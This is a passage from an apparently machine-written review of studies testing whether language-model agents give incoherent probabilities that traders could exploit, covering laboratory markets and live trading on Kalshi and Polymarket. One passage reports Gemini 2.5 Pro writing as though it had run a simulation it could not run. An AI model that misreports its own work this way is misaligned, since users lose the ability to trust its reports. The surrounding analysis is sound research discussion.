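The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, which reason before answering, and Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 32B, which doesn't. When each question was asked in its own conversation, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When a scenario's questions were asked one after another in a single conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers, the share fell sharply for all three models, to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4.

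The table shows some of the prices from separate conversations. The last column gives the guaranteed profit per contract that each pair would allow, calculated from the prices.

| Model | First event | Price | Second event | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election | 0.50 | Someone else wins | 0.55 | 0.025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026 | 0.35 | It does not | 0.88 | 0.115 |
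| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026 | 0.60 | Russia controls at least 75% | 0.80 | 0.100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Conflict between India and Pakistan causes at least 1,000 deaths before 2027 | 0.03 | The death toll reaches four figures | 0.10 | 0.035 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Nvidia's share price closes below $150 on some day in 2026 | 0.70 | It closes below $140 | 0.80 | 0.050 |
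| Qwen 2.5 32B | Nvidia's share price closes below $140 on some day in 2026 | 0.30 | It closes below $130 | 0.60 | 0.150 |

In the Donbas case, an exploiter would buy the 70% contract from the agent for 0.60 and sell the agent the 75% contract for 0.80. If Russia controlled at least 75%, the two payouts would cancel, and if it controlled less than 70%, neither contract would pay, so the exploiter would keep 0.20 in both cases. If the figure were between 70% and 75%, the exploiter would earn a further 1.00.

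Filbry and colleagues chose these examples and don't report the average size of a violation. Their rates count any deviation, however small, so prices of 0.62 and 0.39 for an event and its opposite would count just as much as the Taiwan prices. A scenario with six thresholds also contains 15 pairs of prices, any one of which can fail. Some of the failures may be random, because the researchers asked each question at a temperature of 0.7.

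In a few of the scenarios, the paired questions aren't exact equivalents or opposites. One scenario asks whether Elon Musk will be removed as Tesla's chief executive before 2027 and whether he will still hold the post on 1 January 2027. If he resigned, the answer to both might be no, so the probabilities could reasonably add up to less than 1. Another asks whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots and whether they will "strike down" the same restrictions. Qwen gave 70% for the first and 60% for the second, which Filbry and colleagues list as a violation. But a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so the lower figure makes sense. An exploiter who treated the two contracts as the same bet could lose money.

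The sample is also small. Gemma 4's one failure in 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's three in 30 with anything from 2% to 27%, so the results don't show that Gemma 4 is more consistent. But the fall in the failure rate from more than half to a tenth or less is too large to be chance. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have nothing that keeps their answers consistent across conversations.

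Changing a question's format can have the same effect as rewording it. Dragonevskiy tested open-weight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using the probability a model assigned to an affirmative answer rather than a number it wrote out. Prices were close to coherent within one question format. Across formats, or between a claim and its negation, an exploiter could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per contract, which for a single bet priced twice means a gap of 0.30 between the two prices. The worst conflicts came from a 7-billion-parameter model on facts it was unsure of, which suggests that an exploiter would gain most on topics an agent knows little about.

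Keeping everything in one conversation doesn't protect an agent from Dutch books spread over time, because the agent can still update its probabilities incorrectly when it gets new evidence. Filbry and colleagues tested this with invented proteins. They gave the model the probability of each measurement for each protein, and it had to infer which protein had been measured. In one case, a measurement made the correct probabilities 96.7% for one protein and 3.3% for another. Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7% without reasoning, and the correct figures with reasoning.

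Harder cases required a computer simulation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't run code, it correctly stated that one was needed but then wrote as if it had run it. It gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. Once it could run code, all its answers were within 1.5 percentage points of the correct ones. To profit from such errors, an exploiter would have to predict them and place bets beforehand. But the errors suggest that an agent's exposure to this kind of Dutch book depends heavily on whether its developer lets it reason and run code.

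### Agents built from several models

Some agents divide a task among several models, whose prices can conflict even if each model is consistent. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an exact condition for ruling this out. Suppose each part of a system prices some of the events, and the system uses those prices unchanged. Coherent parts then guarantee a coherent whole if and only if the logical relations between the parts allow every combination of prices that the parts could coherently give on their own.

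Whenever a logical relation between the events that different parts price rules out some combination of outcomes, the parts can each be coherent and still contradict each other. For example, if one part gives a Republican a 60% chance of winning an election and another gives a Democrat 60%, no probability distribution fits both answers, because at most one candidate can win. Checking each part separately would not reveal the problem. If one part prices a rate cut and another prices a hurricane, any two coherent answers fit some distribution, because neither event rules the other in or out.

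The system could avoid this by having every part price every event and then averaging the results, since an average of coherent sets of prices is coherent. But four parts would then need four times as many requests, which dividing up the work is meant to avoid.

The theorem shows only that conflicts are possible, so Kotawala measured how large they are. One question was which sector would produce the largest US stock-market listing by an AI start-up in 2026: infrastructure, model labs, applications or other. Four models each priced one sector without being shown the other three. Their prices were 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, a total of 2.50. An exploiter who sold the system all four contracts would collect 2.50, pay out 1.00 and keep 1.50, or about 0.37 per contract.

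This was the worst of 100 groups of questions Kotawala tested in this way, though every group contained some conflict. Kotawala measures conflict by the straight-line distance from a system's prices to the nearest coherent ones. When exactly one of four events will happen, the guaranteed profit per contract is usually half that distance. The average distance was 0.214, so a typical group of four would allow a profit of about 0.11 per contract.

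The main experiment used 469 groups of questions, most from the consistency tests of Paleka and colleagues and the rest from the prediction market Polymarket. Kotawala randomly assigned the questions in each group to Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B, and repeated this four times, for 1,876 assignments. Before combining the prices, Kotawala adjusted each model's answers to make them coherent across the whole group, so any remaining conflict came from mixing the models.

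The share of assignments with a conflict depended on how the questions were related:

- 94% when exactly one of several events would happen
- 66% for an event and its opposite
- 43% for two events and the event that at least one of them happens
- 33% for two events and the event that both happen

The figure for opposites understates the problem, because about a quarter of the pairs went to a single model by chance and so couldn't conflict. When Kotawala used a fixed rule that split the questions between models, 98.5% of the pairs conflicted. With random assignment, the sum of the probabilities of an event and its opposite differed from 1 by about 0.16 on average, which would allow a profit of 0.08 per contract. That is almost 40 times the figure for GPT-OSS-120B in the stock test, although the questions were very different.

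Part of the conflict remained when all the parts were the same model. With four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, the average distance was between 22% and 60% of what it had been with four different models, depending on the type of question. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the conflict, and for opposites made it larger. If each run's prices were coherent to begin with, the remaining conflict must have come from differences between the runs, because identical runs could not have conflicted. Such differences can occur in commercial services even at a temperature of zero, so Kotawala's conclusion that sampling noise isn't the source doesn't quite follow.

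Stronger models' probabilities had smaller conflicts, but not fewer. Kotawala repeated the Polymarket test with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Their probabilities conflicted in 97.8% of assignments, compared with 94% for the weaker models. The average distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072, or from about 0.06 to 0.04 per contract for a group of four events. GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off, so the test may understate what current systems can do.

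Most of these experiments simulate a system by assigning questions at random, which a real agent wouldn't do. In a more realistic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as a planner, choosing which model should price each event and writing that model's instructions. This reduced the average distance from 0.231 to 0.113 on 20 groups of questions, but all 20 still contained a conflict.

Kotawala then tested whether the conflicts arise because the models can't see one another's questions. In one version, each model received only its own event. In the other, it also received the rest of the list, a statement that the probabilities must add up to 1, and the prices the other models had given. The average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298, with improvements in 16 of the 20 groups. This supports the explanation, but the effect is much weaker than the one Andrews and Sarkar found when one model answered everything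 at once. If four models are shown that their prices add up to 2.50 and each adjusts its own price independently, their combined correction may be too large or too small.

### What conflicting prices cost a bettor

Kotawala also estimated how much these conflicts would cost someone who followed the system's advice when betting. One imagined bettor divides their money among the events in a group in proportion to the system's prices, and a second uses the nearest coherent prices instead. Each is paid according to the share they placed on the event that happens. The first bettor's loss relative to the second, called regret, is the difference between the logarithms of their payoffs.

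The unit is the nat, based on the natural logarithm. A gain of one nat multiplies a bettor's money by about 2.72, and a gain of 0.01 nats increases it by about 1%. Over 1,770 assignments with known outcomes, the second bettor did better by an average of 0.115 nats, or about 12% more money per bet. That average counts an assignment as zero unless exactly one of the events in its group happened. In the 1,252 assignments where exactly one did, the average advantage was 0.168 nats, or about 18%.

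On the same 1,252 assignments, the advantage fell to 0.006 nats, or 0.6%, when the bettors used stricter rules that make the prices coherent before betting, and the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero. So a system that passes its raw prices to a betting program that uses such rules may lose almost nothing from the conflicts, at least when it bets against an ordinary market.

Neither figure measures what an exploiter could take, because the imagined bettors place money on real outcomes and no opponent chooses trades against them. The proportional rule also removes some conflicts. When exactly one of the events will happen, the rule makes the bettor's shares add up to 1, so the comparison is between two ways of making the same prices coherent.

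The rate-cut example shows how much the two measures can differ. With prices of 0.60 and 0.50, the first bettor puts 54.5% of their money on a cut and 45.5% on no cut. The second bettor follows the nearest coherent prices, 0.55 and 0.45, so their split is almost the same. They do better than the first bettor by 0.008 nats if the bank cuts rates and worse by 0.010 nats if it doesn't. An exploiter who could sell both contracts at the original prices would make 0.05 per contract in either case.

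## Do agents accept the bets that their stated probabilities imply?

An agent that puts the chance of a rate cut at 0.60 and the chance of no cut at 0.50 loses money only if it also buys a contract on each outcome at those prices. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, treat such inconsistencies in language models as vulnerabilities and look to rationality for the remedy. According to Andrews, they observe that anyone can exploit models' incoherent probabilities and circular preferences by building Dutch books and money pumps. But someone can build a Dutch book on paper from a model's answers without the model accepting any bet. Andrews's one-sentence description of the chapter leaves open whether any model accepted a bet, how much it lost and how well the remedy worked, so on that description the chapter is evidence of inconsistent answers but not of losses.

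An agent that keeps a half-spread or declines to gamble won't trade at its stated probabilities. Nor will one that sees both offers together and notices that it would pay 1.10 for a payout of 1. The philosopher Rabinowicz, who helped devise the Upfront Money Pump, argues that Dutch books and money pumps work only if the agent decides on each offer separately. An operator's rules may also forbid the trade. And a model may arrive at a different probability when offered a contract at 0.60 than when asked for a forecast, because the prompts are different.

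### The same odds as a forecast and as a bet

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how much models' decisions depend on the form of the question. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which one player has a secret role, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case, they asked for the probability of an event and then posed equivalent decisions in three ways. In one version, the model had to act if the event was at least 20% likely. In another, the penalty for missing the event was four times the penalty for a false alarm. In the third, the model could take a bet that won four points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. To get the highest average score, a model should act in all three versions whenever it thinks the event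 is more than 20% likely. The bet has the same odds as a contract bought for 0.20 that pays 1 if the event happens.

Weaker models often needed a higher probability to take the bet than to act in the other versions. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be ordinary risk aversion. Whatever the cause, this reluctance to bet protects a model from small Dutch books, as a half-spread does.

GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder compared in detail, showed little of this reluctance. A stronger model may therefore lack a protection that weaker models have by accident. If so, its safety depends more on how coherent its probabilities are.

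For the best models, the stated probability was also a good guide to behaviour. Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief from a model's answers to most of the questions about a case, then predicted the answer they had left out. The stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

These results make it more plausible that a capable agent would trade at its stated probabilities, but they cover only some of the trades an exploiter needs. Every bet was on an event happening, at odds equivalent to prices between 0.05 and 0.33, for imaginary points. The rate-cut book requires an agent to buy at 0.50 and 0.60, and other books require it to sell. The test also looked at one event at a time. An agent that bet according to its stated probabilities of 0.60 for a cut and 0.50 for no cut would do well on the test, but would also buy the Dutch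 book.

An agent's stated probability can change between sessions, so an exploiter who asks for a forecast in one session and offers a trade in another may find that the agent's price has changed. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Differences in reasoning explained about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case. A probability usually predicted decisions that followed from the same reasoning better than it predicted decisions in another session.

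### Decisions that reveal more than the forecast

*Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* sets out conditions under which a model's stated probabilities can't be the true beliefs of any rational agent, and applies them to medical diagnosis. In a test of this kind, reported in detail in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate session, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only one group. If more patients in that group turn out to be ill, the model's decisions reflected information that its stated probability left out.

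Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, and found such extra information in all 16 combinations of model setting and task. The amount was usually small for the stronger models. Predicting illness from the decision and the stated probability together, instead of the probability alone, reduced the mean squared error by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Decisions also tended to move in the right direction as the stated probability rose. This trend was clear in nine combinations, and only Llama 4 Scout's decisions about feverish children clearly violated it.

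The price at which an agent trades may therefore be slightly better informed than the probability it states, but it can still be incoherent. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a model's probability for a patient equalled the weighted average of the probabilities it gave after learning one more fact. The gap was typically much larger than for a conventional statistical model, and it wasn't reliably smaller for the models whose decisions best matched their probabilities. An agent can act on probabilities that conflict with each other, which is what an exploiter needs.

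Studies disagree about how closely models act on their stated probabilities. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested whether models bet in the direction of their stated confidence and concluded that confidence and action don't align. This mismatch would make a Dutch book harder to complete, because the exploiter needs the agent to take a particular side of each bet. In contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) finds that models' decisions about whether to accept contracts are approximately rational given their own stated chances of success.

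The contract experiment used a lenient standard of rationality. A model only had to prefer more money to less, and its caution could vary with how much it had already earned. A very cautious model could pass even if it demanded a large margin on every contract.

### From preferences to behaviour

A money pump also requires an agent to act on its answers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them.

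Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. If the models were willing to work for what they preferred, they should have written better when the prize was an outcome they had ranked highly.

Language models did not write better entries when the prize was an outcome they preferred. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the prizes, and favoured the entry written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is consistent with chance. The writers could have done better, since entries written when the prompt urged a strong effort won 76.8% of comparisons with entries written without that encouragement. The improvement was clear in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

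This result casts doubt on the assumption that an agent will give something up to get what it prefers. But it doesn't rule out a money pump, because swapping one item for another is more like the choices that the rankings predicted than like writing an essay. A model might accept a swap for an item that it wouldn't work to get. We would still need to know whether it would pay a dollar to swap, and Zhou and Ackerman didn't charge for choices.

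Experiments in which models spend a budget come closer to that test. Andrews describes one by Chen and colleagues (2023), in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods at varying prices. Its choices scored above 0.997 on average, where 1 means a fixed set of preferences could explain all of them. People in comparable experiments were less consistent. According to Andrews, Wen (2025) found that giving a model a professional role, such as "economist", made its spending much less consistent. This could matter for trading agents, since developers often give them such roles.

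The preferences a model reveals can also depend on the setting. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three models 15 tests of how much they valued their own payoff, another person's payoff, equality and the environment. The same models then played three games with a partner who followed a rule the models knew. In one game, each player decided how much to pay into a shared fund.

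The three models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's in the tests, but almost no weight to their partner's in the games. In every game, all three kept more for themselves than the tests predicted. An agent with equal weights would give up one token so that its partner could gain two, but a purely selfish agent would refuse, so an exploiter who relied on the tests would expect concessions that the agent wouldn't make. The models' choices in one game helped predict their choices in the others, so an exploiter would probably learn more by watching an agent trade than by questioning it.

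Those comparisons used models with no instructions about what to value. When Abels and colleagues gave the models priorities, the models broadly followed them, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between the intended weights and those inferred from each game. But there were exceptions, such as a game about sharing a limited resource, in which models told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.42 instead of 1. An operator who instructs an agent never to accept a losing trade should therefore check whether it refuses such trades, and not only whether it can repeat the instruction.

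### Trading in laboratory markets

Laboratory markets show what agents do when other traders can accept their prices. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a design that economists developed to study bubbles among human traders. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. In every round, cash earns 5% interest and each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. After 30 rounds, the experimenters buy back every share for 14 units.

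A share is worth 14 throughout. Its average dividend is 0.7 per round, the same as 14 units of cash earn, so a trader who cares only about average returns should be indifferent between the two.

Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each of six models, in which 20 copies of the model traded against each other. They also ran three mixed markets with four copies of each model, and 19 markets with human traders. The table shows how far prices typically were from 14, measured by root mean squared error, and each model's average wealth at the end of the mixed markets.

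| Traders | Typical distance from 14 | Final wealth in mixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 680 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 671 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | 688 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | 690 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | 669 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | 674 |
| People | 20.7 | did not take part |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o traded close to the correct price of 14. Grok-2 and Mistral Large produced bubbles that burst, while GPT-3.5's prices kept rising. Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 before recovering. GPT-3.5 had been almost perfectly consistent when dividing budgets, but that evidently didn't prevent it from overpaying in a market.

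Prices stayed near 14 in two of the three mixed markets, and the third had a bubble. Models gained or lost little money to one another overall. Under the rules, an agent that never traded would finish with about 674 on average, and every model finished within about 2.5% of that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most accurate prices in its own markets, but finished behind two models whose prices were less accurate. The experimenters told all the agents to maximise their profits, but didn't assign any of them to look for contradictions in the others' prices.

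A year later, Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, tested 14 frontier models with the same dividends and interest rate over 20 rounds. Bubbles formed, and the agents' forecasts relied too heavily on recent price changes. Like human investors, the agents also tended to sell shares that had risen in value and keep those that had fallen, although a share's purchase price does not affect its current value.

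The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Henning and colleagues emphasise that models traded more rationally than people, but half of the models they tested also produced bubbles. Ouyang and Sui made bubbles larger or smaller with prompts that encouraged or discouraged particular biases. Whether an agent prices an asset correctly seems to depend on the model and its instructions, and a newer model won't necessarily get the price right.

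Ouyang and Sui also asked each agent to forecast prices and rewarded it for forecasts within 2.5 units of the actual price. The agents traded in line with their forecasts, more closely than human investors have in earlier studies. This is some of the most direct evidence that agents act on the numbers they state, although these numbers were expected prices, not probabilities. A predictable error in an agent's forecasts is therefore likely to affect its trades.

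In these markets, a large enough bubble offers sellers a sure profit. Suppose an agent pays 20 for a share and keeps it until the end, when it receives 14 for it. The share pays at most 1.00 per round, which the 20 in cash would have earned anyway. The agent therefore ends up at least 6 units worse off than if it had kept the cash, and the seller ends up at least 6 better off than if they had kept the share. This follows from the market rules, but neither study reports it.

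Paying 20 is consistent if the buyer expects to resell the share for 22, in which case whoever holds the share at the end takes the loss. The number of shares the exploiter owns also limits their profit, because Ouyang and Sui don't allow traders to sell shares they don't have.

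## How have AI agents fared on live prediction markets?

In the laboratory markets, models traded an invented asset with one another. On Kalshi and Polymarket, agents trade against people and other software, and payouts depend on real events. Researchers have tested agents on both exchanges, some with real money and some on recorded prices. Most of the agents lost money, and contradictory prices are only one of several possible reasons.

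### Accepting prices and posting them

A contract on either exchange comes in two versions. YES pays $1 if the event happens, and NO pays $1 if it doesn't. Buying NO for $0.40 is equivalent to selling YES for $0.60. Polymarket groups related contracts into events. *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) gives the example of "Who will win the 2026 World Cup?", which includes a separate contract on France.

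Each contract has an order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell at particular prices. Someone who wants to trade at once accepts the best offer, and someone willing to wait posts a new one. Kalshi charges a fee either way, but the fee for accepting an offer is four times the fee for posting one, according to the schedule in *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026).

After the event, the exchange pays whoever holds the winning side under the contract's written rules, which can be narrower than the contract's title suggests. One Polymarket contract asked whether crude oil would hit $100 by the end of March 2026. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that only the official settlement price counted, so a brief rise above $100 during the day would not have been enough.

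An agent that only accepts offers never has to announce a price. Suppose it values YES on a rate cut at 0.60 and NO at 0.50, and other traders are selling them at 0.58 and 0.45. Both prices are below its valuations, so it buys both for 1.03 and is certain to lose 0.03. The same valuations cost the agent 0.10 in the opening example, where no other seller competed with the exploiter.

Standing orders expose an agent more, because other traders choose which to accept. Suppose an agent offers to sell for 0.35 a contract that pays if Bitcoin ends the day above $90,000, and to buy for 0.40 one that pays if it ends above $95,000. An exploiter who accepts both offers collects 0.05 and can't lose, since any price above $95,000 is also above $90,000.

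Other traders also limit this danger. If someone is already selling the $95,000 contract for 0.38, the agent's order to buy at 0.40 goes through immediately instead of staying on the list. Conflicting orders can therefore remain only where other people's offers leave a gap, and the gaps are widest in contracts that few people trade.

### Six models with $10,000 each

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Each agent made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. It received current prices, its own cash and positions, and its recent results, and it could search the web and keep notes. It could choose from 29 series of contracts on subjects such as the weather, share indices, politics and sport.

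Each agent had instructions to maximise profit and to trade only when it expected a gain. Software outside the model stopped the agent from spending more than it had or putting more than 15% of its account into one market. Nobody could overrule an individual trade. From 9 February the same models also traded with real money on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for contracts.

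| Model | Kalshi return | Kalshi trades | Settled Kalshi positions won | Polymarket return | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% | −0.1% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% | −1.9% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% | −0.4% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% | −2.7% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% | −1.8% | 155 |
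| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% | 0.0% | 0 |

The models lost between 16.0% and 30.8% on Kalshi, but only 1.1% on average on Polymarket. They had less time on Polymarket and mostly traded less there, and one never traded. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the models also chose better contracts there or simply found more favourable prices.

The reported average Kalshi loss over the same four weeks, 22.6%, is hard to reconcile with the other reported figures. The accounts were already down 13.8% on average by 14 February and finished down 24.0%, a fall of about 12% over the last 23 days. The Polymarket losses were much smaller, whichever Kalshi figure is used.

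Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to accuracy, measured by how often a model's first purchase in a market was right. They rank the ability to put more money on correct bets second, and found that the amount of research a model did made no clear difference. The table supports this explanation only loosely, since GLM-4.7 lost the least on Kalshi even though it won fewer than a third of its settled positions. The share of positions won is also a crude measure of skill, because a contract bought for 0.20 is profitable on average if it wins more than 20% of the time.

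Luck matters over periods this short. In an earlier 23-day run on Kalshi, the same version of Grok 4.20 gained 10.9% with real money. Zhang and colleagues also ran four newer models with simulated money for three days. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.0% on Polymarket and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1%, but three days is far too short to show which model trades better.

Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled Kalshi positions were on the weather. Weather contracts come in related groups. For example, Arora and Malpani's recording of the market on New York's high temperature for one January day contains six contracts. An agent with incoherent probabilities therefore had many chances to buy contradictory positions. Zhang and colleagues don't attribute any losses to contradictory positions, and they don't report checking for them.

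They describe Grok 4.20 losing 9% of its account in about five hours on 11 February, when several correlated positions settled against it at once. Such positions are close to the opposite of a Dutch book, which guarantees a loss, because they can also all win together.

The agents in this test could only accept prices that other people had posted, so they had no conflicting quotes for an exploiter to trade against. Zhang and colleagues plan to let agents place standing orders in a later version.

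### Replays and simulated portfolios

Arora and Malpani let their agent post standing orders, but tested it on a replay of recorded Kalshi markets from January 2026. The recordings covered four events, on Bitcoin's price, New York's temperature, college football and professional football. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and started each event with $1,000.

The language model lost $110.62 in total, while a program that traded at random lost $5.13. A simple rule that bought when a price fell unusually far below its recent average, and sold when it rose unusually far above, gained $66.68. The language model did about as badly per contract as the random program, losing 5.3 cents compared with 6.2 cents. It lost more in total because it traded 25 times as many contracts (2,077 compared with 83).

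The agent's losses are no evidence that it was hurt by pricing related contracts inconsistently. It lost 4.9 cents per contract on the Bitcoin event, which had 23 related contracts and so offered the most opportunities for contradiction, but 23 cents per contract on college football, which had two. More than half of its total loss came from the Bitcoin event, but it also traded most heavily there. Other traders could not have exploited the agent's standing orders, because their actions were already fixed in the recording.

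Cheng and colleagues tested seven models on Polymarket order books and news from 6 to 12 February 2026, and calculated what each purchase would have cost at the recorded offers. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash gained 17.6% and Gemini 3 Flash gained 6.2%, while the other five lost between 9.2% and 25.2%. Even the two profitable models' returns shrank as orders grew from $10 to $1,000, because larger orders used up the best offers.

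GPT-OSS-120B lost 17.8%, the second-worst result, although it had given the most coherent prices of the 15 models in Andrews and Sarkar's stock test. The questions in that test were very different, but the loss is what one would expect if coherence gives little protection against better-informed traders.

The models in this test also had to name the strategy behind each trade. Six of the seven lost money on the trades they called arbitrage, with DeepSeek-V3.2 losing 35.4% on them. A real arbitrage can't lose money, so the models must have misjudged the prices or bought the wrong amounts. Wrong amounts were likely because the simulation sized each purchase by the model's confidence. Someone who buys two opposite contracts to lock in a profit needs the same number of each, but $10 buys 50 contracts at 0.20 and only 13 at 0.75. The losses suggest that models may handle related contracts badly,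 but they don't show that anyone exploited the models.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) followed 21 models as they managed simulated portfolios at live prices from August to October 2025. Seventeen lost money on ten Polymarket contracts. Returns averaged −22% and ranged from −58% for a reasoning version of Qwen3 to +21% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. All 21 made money in a parallel test on US shares, but shareholders can all gain when the market rises, whereas traders on a prediction market can gain only what others lose.

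In this test, Yu and colleagues charged no fees and ignored the gap between buying and selling prices. Their instructions prohibited the agents from holding YES and NO on the same question, and they kept only one contract from each event, which made the most obvious kinds of Dutch book impossible. The average loss was still about as large as on Kalshi, so agents can evidently lose this much without holding contradictory positions.

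### Why agents lose

Losing money on a prediction market is normal. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* cites an analysis in which more than half of the accounts that bet on the November 2026 elections lost money. Losses can have several causes, which call for different remedies.

**Forecasting errors** are the most obvious cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) had five models forecast 300 Kalshi events without trading. About 40% of the events happened, so always answering 40% would have given a Brier score of 0.24. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better, at 0.227, and GPT-5.2 did worst, at 0.433.

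GPT-5.2's score may result from a misunderstanding. Nel asked for each model's confidence that the answer was yes. GPT-5.2 answered no 231 times but gave a figure below 50% only once, so its figures probably expressed confidence in whichever answer it gave. A trading program that treated such a figure as a price could pay 0.90 for a yes contract worth 0.10 by the model's own estimate. *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, which uses different live questions, reports that many models' probabilities match the outcomes fairly well.

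Poor bet sizing can make an agent lose much more money on the same forecasts. Wang and colleagues took forecasts their agent made while trading on Polymarket and calculated the return under five rules for choosing and sizing bets. Betting $10 on every contract that looked cheap lost 10.7%, while betting more on the contracts that looked cheapest lost 55.5%.

The best rule gained 15.9%. It rejected trades that failed certain checks, such as a minimum level of model confidence, and staked a quarter of the Kelly stake on the rest. The Kelly stake is the one that makes a bettor's money grow fastest in the long run if the probabilities are right. Wang and colleagues designed the winning rule and had at most 58 trades to test it on, so the exact figures may not replicate. But every rule used the same forecasts, so the differences in returns must come from which bets each rule chose and how much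 it staked.

**Trading costs** add up for an agent that trades often. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between buying and selling prices is often 2 to 5 cents, so an agent that pays 50 cents for a contract might resell it for only 48. Running the model also costs money. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?*, built software that uses an agent's records to compare these costs with what its decisions earned. They found that DeepSeek-V3.2 chose poor assets, while GLM-4.7 traded at the wrong times.

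**Adverse selection** means that other traders are most willing to trade with an agent when the agent is making a mistake. In Prediction Arena, agents sometimes worked from outdated prices, and their orders often failed because nobody was still offering the price they wanted. Suppose an agent decides to buy at 0.55. If news has just made the event more likely, sellers have raised their prices and the order fails, but if the news has made it less likely, they will gladly sell at 0.55. The agent therefore misses more of its good trades than its bad ones. This problem doesn't show up in simulations where every trade goes through.

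The problem is worse for standing orders, which stay open while the agent does something else, so the first person to read the news can trade at the old price.

Incoherence can cause losses without leading to a Dutch book. Suppose the agent that values a cut at 0.60 and no cut at 0.50 finds YES on sale at 0.62 and NO at 0.42. It buys only NO. If the true chance of no cut is 0.39, it loses 0.03 on average, and its records show one poor bet instead of a guaranteed loss. An agent that looks for bargains also tends to pick the contracts it overvalues most. This may be why betting most on the apparent bargains did so badly in Wang and colleagues' test, though errors in coherent forecasts would have the same effect.

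### Finding a Dutch book in trading records

The simplest sign of a Dutch book is that an agent has paid more than $1 in total for a YES and a NO contract on the same event. Many contradictions involve contracts on different events, so a full check has to cover all the agent's positions on related events. For every possible outcome, the investigator adds up what the positions would pay and compares the total with what they cost. If the cost exceeds the payout in every outcome, the agent is certain to lose money.

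Take the two Bitcoin contracts again. Suppose an agent holds YES on a price above $95,000, bought for 0.45, and NO on a price above $90,000, bought for 0.60:

| Bitcoin's price | YES on above $95,000 pays | NO on above $90,000 pays | Result after paying 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 or less | 0 | 1 | −0.05 |
| Above $90,000, up to $95,000 | 0 | 0 | −1.05 |
| Above $95,000 | 1 | 0 | −0.05 |

The agent loses at least 0.05 whatever happens, although it never bought both sides of one contract, so a search for YES and NO purchases on the same question would miss the loss.

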